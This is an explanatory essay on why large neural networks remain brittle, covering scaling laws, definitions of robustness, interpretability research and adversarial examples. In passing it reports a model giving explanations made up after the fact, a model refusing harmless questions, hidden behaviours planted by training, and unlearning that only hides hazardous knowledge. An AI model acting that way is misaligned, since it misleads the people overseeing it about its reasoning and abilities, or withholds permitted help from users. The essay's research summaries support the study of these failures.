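# Why Large Neural Networks Remain Brittle: Opacity, Scale and the Limits of Testing

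## Large neural networks and what it means for one to be robust

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a page of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large network has billions of them or more. Engineers call a trained network a model. Models now write software, read medical scans and find mathematical proofs. But they are also brittle, which means that a model that does well on ordinary tests can fail on an input that someone altered to mislead it or that differs from its training material. Robustness is the opposite of brittleness, and researchers disagree about how much more robust models become as they get larger.

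### How a network gets its abilities

Developers train a neural network on examples instead of writing the rules it uses to spot a tumour or finish a sentence. They start with more or less random parameters, show the network an example and compute its loss, a number that grows with the error of the prediction. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

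Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks this way with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode vocabulary and word position. A typical run updated the parameters 250,000 times, each time after processing 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. Such training favours whatever lowers the loss. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness, describe machine learning as a field that puts predictive performance ahead of faithful representation, so that capturing how a subject really works matters only so far as it helps a model predict.

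A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a network will do well on new data, since a network with enough parameters may have memorised the examples. Developers therefore hold some data back for testing. Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens of text. Developers usually divide the data at random into three separate parts, as Freiesleben and Grote describe. They train the network on the first, use the second to choose the settings of the training run, and set the third aside until the end, when they use it to estimate the error to expect on new data.

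That estimate depends on the assumption that new data will come from the same source as the old. Checking this statistically takes vast data sets and a lot of computation, so developers mostly justify it from what they know of the field. If the assumption holds, a good held-out score is excellent evidence of how the network will perform on more data of the same kind, but the score alone doesn't show how it will perform on other kinds.

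### Why developers built larger models

Kaplan and colleagues found that the held-out loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. With plenty of data, and with N standing for the number of parameters, the curve is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Similar curves hold for the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050. These are scaling laws. The returns look poor at first sight: by the last exponent, ten times the computation trims the loss by about 11%, and halving it would take around a million times as much. But the returns were steady over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could fit the curve on small, cheap models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it.

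Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra computation should go mainly into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers revised that advice after finding that the number of training tokens should double whenever the number of parameters does. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, over four times as many tokens as its predecessor Gopher, using a similar amount of computation. The finding changed how developers should divide computation between model size and data, but it didn't weaken the case for scaling up.

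Researchers have not yet settled why the curves take this shape. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a popular suggestion that power laws in the data produce the power law in the loss. One version supposes that a model has to learn many separate tasks, a few common and most rare. If that is right, a rare situation hardly affects the average loss, which can fall a long way while the model still mishandles that situation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, cautions that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without fully explaining what causes it.

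One of the 2020 results bears on robustness and favours scale. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on text unlike the training set, including books and Wikipedia. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell along with the loss on familiar text, so larger models did get better at unfamiliar material. However, the test text was all ordinary writing, and the loss was an average.

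The models that came out of this effort are very capable. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it working with Anthropic's model Claude, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports two solved problems in black-hole physics and a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. How well models do everyday work is less settled. In *How good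 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

### Robust to what, and how robust

In everyday speech a coffee machine is robust, full stop. That won't do for a model, because for any model there are some conditions under which it does badly. Freiesleben and Grote make the notion precise with four components. There is a target, the thing that should stay stable, and a modifier, the thing that changes. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how much movement in the target is acceptable. The target is robust if no change in the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with T for the target, T_m for the target after change m, D for the domain and α for the tolerance:

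distance(T, T_m) ≤ α for every m in D

For a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the target might be its error rate, the modifier the make of X-ray machine, the domain the five machines a hospital owns, and the tolerance two percentage points. The model could meet that standard and still fail on a sixth machine. The tolerance also varies with the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote contrast a model that supports clinical decisions with one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers, where much more error is acceptable.

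Their definition measures change from a starting point, so a model that was wrong 40% of the time under all conditions would count as perfectly stable. They add that robustness is only worth assessing in a model that already does well on data like its training data. In practice, it is simpler to limit the error itself and call a model robust if its errors stay below a stated level under a stated set of changes.

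### Average and worst-case error

Accuracy usually means average accuracy, which can be a very poor guide to robustness. Suppose a test has 100 inputs, each with 1,000 permitted variants, such as small changes in lighting or wording that leave the right answer obvious. If a model fails on exactly one variant of each input, it is right on 99,900 of 100,000 cases, an average accuracy of 99.9%. But its worst-case error, the share of inputs with at least one permitted variant that makes it fail, is 100%, so its worst-case accuracy is 0%.

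If the same 100 failures had all fallen on variants of a single input, the average accuracy would still be 99.9%, but the worst-case error would be only 1%. The average therefore barely constrains the worst case. When each input has one bad variant in a thousand, a tester who picks one variant of each input at random will see a perfect score about nine times in ten (0.999 to the hundredth power is 0.905), while an attacker who can try all thousand variants of an input will always find the bad one.

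Real measurements show a milder form of this pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran every question six times and estimated how often a single try succeeds and how often a model gets a whole family right in sixteen tries, four on each variant.

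| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of the drop comes from compounding, because each family gives a model sixteen chances to fail instead of one. If each try were an independent draw with a 97.8% chance of success, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the top row, would pass only about 70% of the families. It passes 92.4% because its failures are concentrated in roughly 2% of the questions, which it misses nearly every time. Models usually answer the neighbouring variants correctly. Among the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one failed question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant,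 which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three variants together had 11.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. A single person, trying once, also missed some, getting 90.8% of the original questions right. Sixteen tries fall short of a true worst-case test, which would include every permitted variant. The study does show that a model can score very high on average and still fail repeatably on specific inputs very similar to ones it handles without difficulty.

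Calibration is another property that people easily mistake for robustness. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that it is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns a confidence of 70%. That is useful to know, but it is again an average over cases, weighted by how often they come up. Freiesleben and Grote draw the contrast with estimates of uncertainty in general: an unlikely outlier may barely affect the estimate, whereas one outlier inside the domain is enough to break robustness. Models don't reliably flag their errors in any case. On questions that they failed, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. (Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers, so it is unclear whether doubt goes with error at all.)

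A model with exactly the aims its developers wanted isn't necessarily robust either, because it can still miscount the mugs. Precautions can even cause failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused harmless questions in 1.6% of its tries, which lowered its sixteen-try score by 4.4 percentage points.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for thinking that large models remain brittle goes like this:

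1. A model's abilities come from fitted parameters, not from rules that anyone wrote.
2. Nobody can yet read from the parameters how the model will treat an untried input.
3. Trust in the model therefore rests on testing.
4. Tests cover few of the possible inputs, and attackers and changed conditions supply others on which effective models fail.
5. More scale does not by itself remove these failures.

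Conclusion: a model can be highly effective and still not robust enough for uses in which failure is costly.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound because it is worded with "can", so one robust model would not refute it. For today's models, premise 4 is almost enough to establish it. Premises 1 to 3 explain why the failures are surprising and why developers can't just look up the faulty rule and correct it. Premise 5 answers the obvious objection that we need only wait for the next, larger model.

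Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, although developers choose the data and the loss, and often put hand-written filters around the finished model. Premise 2 concerns opacity, which means that nobody can read the reasons for an output from the parameters, even though anyone may inspect them. The word "yet" in premise 2 matters because better methods of reading networks would weaken the premise.

The step to premise 3 has a gap, because a model's brittleness hardly matters when its output comes with a proof that a machine can check. With the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, nobody had to trust Claude, because dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code and several independent programs, some in different programming languages, checked the logic. But diagnoses and commands to a car's brakes don't come with such proofs.

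The models of Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and read passages of 1,024 tokens, so the number of possible passages has more than 4,800 digits, and testers can try only a sample. Nearly all of the possible passages are gibberish, and a model often treats similar inputs alike, which is why a sample can give a useful estimate of average performance. That estimate is less reliable once conditions change. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, observe that models with impressive accuracy in training often fail in unexpected ways in the real world. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that graded eye scans as well as certified specialists did but could not grade many of the scans from clinics in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

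Premise 5 is the most open to dispute. The 2020 finding on unfamiliar text counts against a strong reading of it, and so do the 2026 figures, in which a company's larger models mostly answered more consistently than its smaller ones. There were exceptions, such as Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 85.8% on the sixteen-try measure, while the flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%. A model's place in a product range is also only a rough proxy for scale, since models differ in training as well as size. More importantly, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so nobody was searching for those models' weaknesses. Someone who does search needs only one failing variant per input, and even a steep fall in average error does not show that no failing variants remain.

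## What it means that a model's internal logic is not understood

Premise 2 was that nobody can yet read from a model's parameters how it will treat an untried input. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three reasons people may not understand a model: the owner may keep it secret, the user may lack the training to follow code and statistics, or it may remain obscure even to experts who can inspect all of it. Publishing the model solves the first problem and hiring an expert can solve the second, but neither helps experts who cannot understand the model themselves. "Opacity" here refers to this third problem.

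Secrecy is the first obstacle for outsiders who want to understand Anthropic's Claude models, because the company doesn't publish their parameters. Its own researchers have full access, but they write in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that they still don't understand how models do most of what they do.

### What it would take to understand a model

There are several precise accounts of what it takes to understand a computation, and a large language model satisfies some of them better than others. One example is Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with about 32 billion parameters, which anyone can download and inspect.

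Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know every element of it that matters for knowing whether the result is right. The process is essentially opaque if the kind of being they are makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements. A long proof is opaque to someone who skipped a page, but only until they read that page. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. This fits neural networks because researchers understand some parts of them much better than others.

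In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Size can matter more than the type of model. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

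In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run of the program, with particular hardware and data.

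| Notion | What it requires | Does Qwen3-32B have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic transparency (Humphreys) | Knowing every element that matters to the result | No, and an unaided person probably never could |
| Simulatability (Lipton) | Working through the whole calculation in reasonable time | No |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | An intuitive meaning for every part | Partly: tokens have one, single parameters don't, and researchers disagree about neurons |
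| Run transparency (Creel) | A record of what happened on one occasion | Largely: anyone with the hardware can log the intermediate numbers |
| Structural transparency (Creel) | Knowing how the code produces the result | Only in the thin sense that one can trace each step |
| Functional transparency (Creel) | Knowing the rules that the trained network follows | No |

The model is far from simulatable. Each new token takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about a thousand years to produce a single token. Humphreys partly attributes opacity to the speed of computers, but Creel replies that speed isn't the obstacle, because one can always examine the record afterwards. The obstacles are the size of that record and the fact that even tracing every step wouldn't show how much each neuron contributed or why the network gave that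 answer. Premise 2 is mainly about this lack of functional transparency.

Asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for understanding its internal logic. Lipton warned that a system trained to produce explanations may produce plausible ones that don't describe how it reached its decision. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a calculation in which Claude settled on the final number first and then worked out steps that would lead to it. Lipton notes that people, too, may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another.

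### How much researchers can now read

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. Many of the model's neurons, small units that each produce a single number called an activation, seemed to have several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore built a replacement that imitated most of the neurons with 30 million "features", each of which is active only rarely and often matches a concept that a person can name. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features had activated which others on the way to the answer, then removed the links that contributed little.

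In one example, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. The model also used a more direct route. Because the graph describes the replacement model and not Claude itself, the researchers then tested Claude directly, and when they suppressed its Texas features and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento.

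*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a medical case from the same research. The prompt described a pregnant patient with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and the model's leading diagnosis was preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the model stopped recommending a question about a symptom of that condition and instead recommended asking about decreased appetite, which fits its second diagnosis, a biliary disorder.

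So at least some answers rest on a sensible chain of steps, but it is unclear how many. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases they published are successes, which they call a biased sample.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that using a second network to interpret the first may be unnecessary. Many researchers had given up on neurons because of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field misread the evidence. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a "neuron pole". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these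 poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata says the 90% figure is rough. It depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job that expanded, but a stricter judge could count two.

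A month later, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provided support. It examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still have unrelated uses on different occasions. For example, one neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

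Naming a model's parts makes it more decomposable, but the whole can still be too large to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The increase ranged from 1.4-fold in the Granite family to about twentyfold in Google's Gemma 3, from about 14,000 neurons in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At one second per neuron, a person would need about four hours to go through a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and more than three days in the largest. By this measure, larger models are harder to follow. This result doesn't refute the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested.

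Researchers may also find meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several standard methods can give plausible explanations of networks that have random parameters and have learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a brain scan, analyzed with a then-standard method, appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Their warning includes causal methods, which alter a model's internals. Still, altering the Texas feature probably would not have changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento if the feature were imaginary.

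### What these findings let one predict

Understanding a model's internal logic would help researchers predict its behaviour over a set of inputs too large to run, and a claim of robustness is a claim about such a set. Researchers don't need interpretability to find out what a model does with a single new input, because they can run the model on it.

Some findings do extend to text that hasn't been tested. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a second AI model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written using the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

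Predicting the model's answer is much harder because it depends on thousands of neurons acting together. The graphs of Lindsey and colleagues don't solve this problem, because each applies to a single prompt. Parts of the graph, including the pattern by which the model moves information between words, change with the input. Someone who had seen the Dallas graph might reasonably guess that the model could also name the capital of the state containing Oakland, and it can. But they could not rule out that an odd spelling, or a misleading sentence before the question, would activate a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it.

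The parts of a model that researchers describe least well could matter most under attack. Tigges and colleagues found that they could describe strong neuron activations more precisely than weak ones. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, the loss rose by only 2.9%. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, and activations that hardly affect it might still add up on an input that an attacker designed to make them do so.

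Premise 2 is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, but it still holds. Researchers now know a good deal about what individual neurons respond to and can check some chains of reasoning, but they cannot predict from the parameters how a model will answer across a large set of untried inputs. Secrecy makes this harder for outsiders. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but regrets that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to models with undisclosed designs, though the writer expects that some of it will.

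### Whether opacity makes a model brittle

Knowing whether anyone understands a model's internal logic is not enough to tell whether it will break, because some readable models are brittle and some opaque systems are fairly robust.

Credit scoring models can be brittle even when people can read their logic. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The inputs are familiar, such as the number of late payments and the ratio of debt to available credit, so anyone who has the weights can read the entire model. Yet borrowers can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, for example by getting a higher credit limit and spending the same amount, which lowers their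 debt ratio. Borrowers who can read the weights can do this more easily because they know which inputs to change. Image classifiers that use logistic regression are also easy to fool, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the sum.

Human vision is opaque, but it isn't brittle in the way image networks are. Nobody can list the rules by which they recognise a face, and Lipton observes that people have none of the forms of transparency he defines. But people don't make the mistakes that image networks make when someone alters a picture too slightly for a human to notice.

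The comparison makes people look a little more reliable than they are. We fall for optical illusions, and the person who took the "easy" test of Kelly and colleagues missed about 9% of the questions. More importantly, an attacker can copy a network and try millions of altered images on it. Nobody can do that with a human brain, so our vision may also fail on images that no one has found. We can safely say only that human vision is comparatively robust, but that is enough for a counterexample.

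Opacity is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for brittleness. The two might still share a cause in some networks. One hypothesis is that when concepts share neurons, a network becomes both harder to understand and easier to fool. Even if that is right, making a network easier to understand would not automatically make it robust.

### Prediction, diagnosis and repair

Opacity takes away the usual means of dealing with brittleness. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, opacity makes failures hard to diagnose, fix or rule out.

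Lipton describes a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. In the hospital records, asthma patients died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, those patients would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem, since the asthma patients in the test data had received the extra care too. A doctor who can read the model can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and have the rule removed, but if the model is opaque, someone has to think of testing for it.

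Readable software also has hidden errors. Creel describes two standard cosmology programs whose errors went unnoticed until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomical project, ran the same calculation on both and compared the results. Once the scientists knew something was wrong, they could go through the code and the numerical details until the programs agreed, but a neural network has no equivalent lines of code to check.

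Looking inside a network can sometimes explain a failure and help predict others. In 2021, Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name, including one that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the word "spider". Such neurons explain why CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. Someone who had seen only the mistake might have blamed the lighting or the shape of the paper. The finding also gives reason to expect the same kind of error with other written labels on other objects.

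Repair is harder because there is seldom a single faulty part to replace. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Their second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examined "unlearning", training meant to delete hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested lowered the model's score on questions about that knowledge but appeared to hide it rather than remove it. Someone with only the test scores would have thought the repair had worked. Examining neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model, although neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

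### Models that people can read

One response to opacity is to avoid opaque models wherever failure could do serious harm, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019. Many researchers were then trying to explain opaque models after the fact, often by fitting a second, simpler model to their outputs. Rudin objected that any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always agreed with the original model, the original would be unnecessary. In her view, judges and doctors would be better off with a model they can understand without a separate explanation.

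Rudin also denied that interpretable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. Her best-known example is a short set of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use. But such models are readable only if they are small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of inherently interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can understand a whole tree.

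The main reply to Rudin is that her strongest evidence comes from tabular data. Models receive language as tokens and images as pixels, and a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. No inherently interpretable model has matched large networks on either kind of data. Rudin has worked on image classifiers that justify a decision by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, but these rely on a deep network to judge the resemblance. Lipton worried that some arguments against black boxes would exclude any model able to match people on complex tasks, and that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust could hinder better health care.

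Both sides can be right, because they are mostly considering different tasks. When a court or a bank judges someone on a dozen recorded facts, Rudin's argument is strong, and anyone who prefers an opaque model should have to show that it performs better. For reading scans or answering questions in ordinary language, the realistic alternative to an opaque model is usually a human expert, whose judgement is also opaque. Even a readable model needs testing against people who try to manipulate its output, as lenders have learned from credit scores.

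## Adversarial examples and why they exist

An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected that a change too small for a person to see would not affect how a good image classifier labels an image. But when they searched for small changes that did affect the label, they found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

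One of these networks was AlexNet, whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest had drawn many researchers to deep learning. Szegedy and colleagues took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and altered each one until AlexNet labelled it an ostrich. The typical pixel changed by about 0.65% of the range from black to white.

They also compared chosen changes with random ones on images of handwritten digits. Chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for people to read, but 51% were still labeled correctly.

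Images altered to fool one network often fooled others too, even networks trained on entirely different images. This effect is called transfer, and its rate varied a lot. Digits altered to fool one small network fooled a slightly smaller one 20.3% of the time, but the rate in the other direction was only 6.6%. Because of transfer, an attacker may not need access to the model they want to fool, since they can attack a network of their own and reuse the altered images. Transfer also suggests that the errors are not just accidents of a single training run.

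The search was slow, but a year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way to alter an image in a single step. The altered digits looked grainy, but people could still read them easily. A network that normally made very few mistakes got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The faster method also made it practical to train a network on altered images. After such training, a larger version of the network got only 17.9% of altered digits wrong, although its average confidence in those errors was still 81.4%.

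### Attack and training as one problem

An attacker looks for the permitted change that most raises the model's error, and adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error low even after that change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined the two in one formula:

min over θ of E_(x,y)∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

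In the formula, x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the right answer. The attacker adds a change δ from S, the set of permitted changes. For images, S often lets every pixel change by up to a fixed amount, such as 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. L is the loss of a model with parameters θ on the altered input. The "max" represents the attack, in which the attacker picks the permitted change that gives the highest loss.

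E_(x,y)∼D is an average over inputs x and answers y drawn from the data source D. The "min" represents training, which adjusts θ to make that average as small as possible. Without δ and the "max", the formula would describe ordinary training. Like worst-case error, the full formula takes the worst change for each input and averages over inputs, but it uses the loss instead of a count of mistakes.

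A model that achieves a very low value is robust to every change in S, whatever method an attacker uses to find one. It may still fail on changes outside S, such as a rotation of the picture if S covers only small changes to each pixel.

The maximum is also hard to find, because the loss around an image has many peaks and nobody can check every δ. Instead, the attacker (or the developer, during training) starts from a random permitted change and adjusts it step by step in whatever direction raises the loss, without leaving S. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The peaks they found were all about equally high, which suggests that such a search seldom misses a much higher one. Only a mathematical proof, known as certified robustness, could rule out a much higher peak.

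Adversarial training helped a great deal but did not solve the problem. Against the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, their best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time, but their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was right only 46% of the time. They also found that a network needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

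### Many small changes that add up

Researchers first suspected that networks were easy to fool because they were so irregular, with small pockets of error scattered among the right answers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like a simple weighted sum.

Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results to get a score. It answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. An attacker may change each input by 0.01. To raise the score, they increase every input with a positive weight and decrease every input with a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, so all 10,000 together add 10.

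If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, each change still moves the score by 0.001, but about half raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The total movement typically grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score typically moves by 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. The chosen change typically moves the score 100 times as far as the random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so with a million inputs it would be 1,000.

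A shift of 10 can easily change the answer. If the inputs are typically about 1 in size and unrelated to one another, the same square-root rule gives typical scores of around 10, positive or negative. An attacker can then cancel a typical score by changing every input by 1%.

Random noise is therefore a poor test of robustness. In this example, fewer than one in a million random changes would move the score by 0.5 or more, and a change would move it by 10 only if all 10,000 coin tosses came out right. Training on random noise also does little to protect a network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise as large as the attack, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise.

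Real networks are more complex than weighted sums, but many of their components are close to linear because designers have found such components easier to train. The one-step attack calculates the best change by treating the whole network as linear, and its success is evidence that this approximation is good enough. Truly linear models are just as easy to fool. When Goodfellow and colleagues used logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

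Linearity can't be the whole explanation, though. Mądry and colleagues found changes that fooled a network even though a linear approximation at the original image would predict a lower loss. Linearity also doesn't explain why a network gives weight to details that people ignore. That depends partly on the training data, since the same kind of network can become harder to fool when trained on different images.

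### Useful patterns that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks learn patterns that do predict the right answer but that small changes to the input can reverse. Ordinary training rewards a pattern for being predictive, whether or not a person could see it. A cat's ears and a faint texture in its fur might both help a network identify it, but an attacker can alter the texture without anyone noticing.

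Their definition covers the case of two classes, with the right answer y written as 1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the right answer:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

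To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image a new class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might get an almost invisible change and the label "cat", so the images looked mislabelled. The team then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images.

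In a stricter version, all images of a class got the same wrong label, so every dog, for example, was labelled "frog". A network that learned only from the visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and score worse than guessing. The trained network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from the tiny changes, and the same patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the stricter one.

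The theory also explains transfer, since two networks trained on similar photographs will tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that a pattern may help a network match images to labels without capturing anything important about the images. They tried three other training methods, which learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. Under the least favourable method, CIFAR-10 images built from robust features gave 79.1% of the performance achieved with ordinary images, while those built from non-robust features gave only 30.7%. Non-robust features therefore seem more like shortcuts that suit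 one way of training than general facts about images, but a classifier that relies on them is still open to attack.

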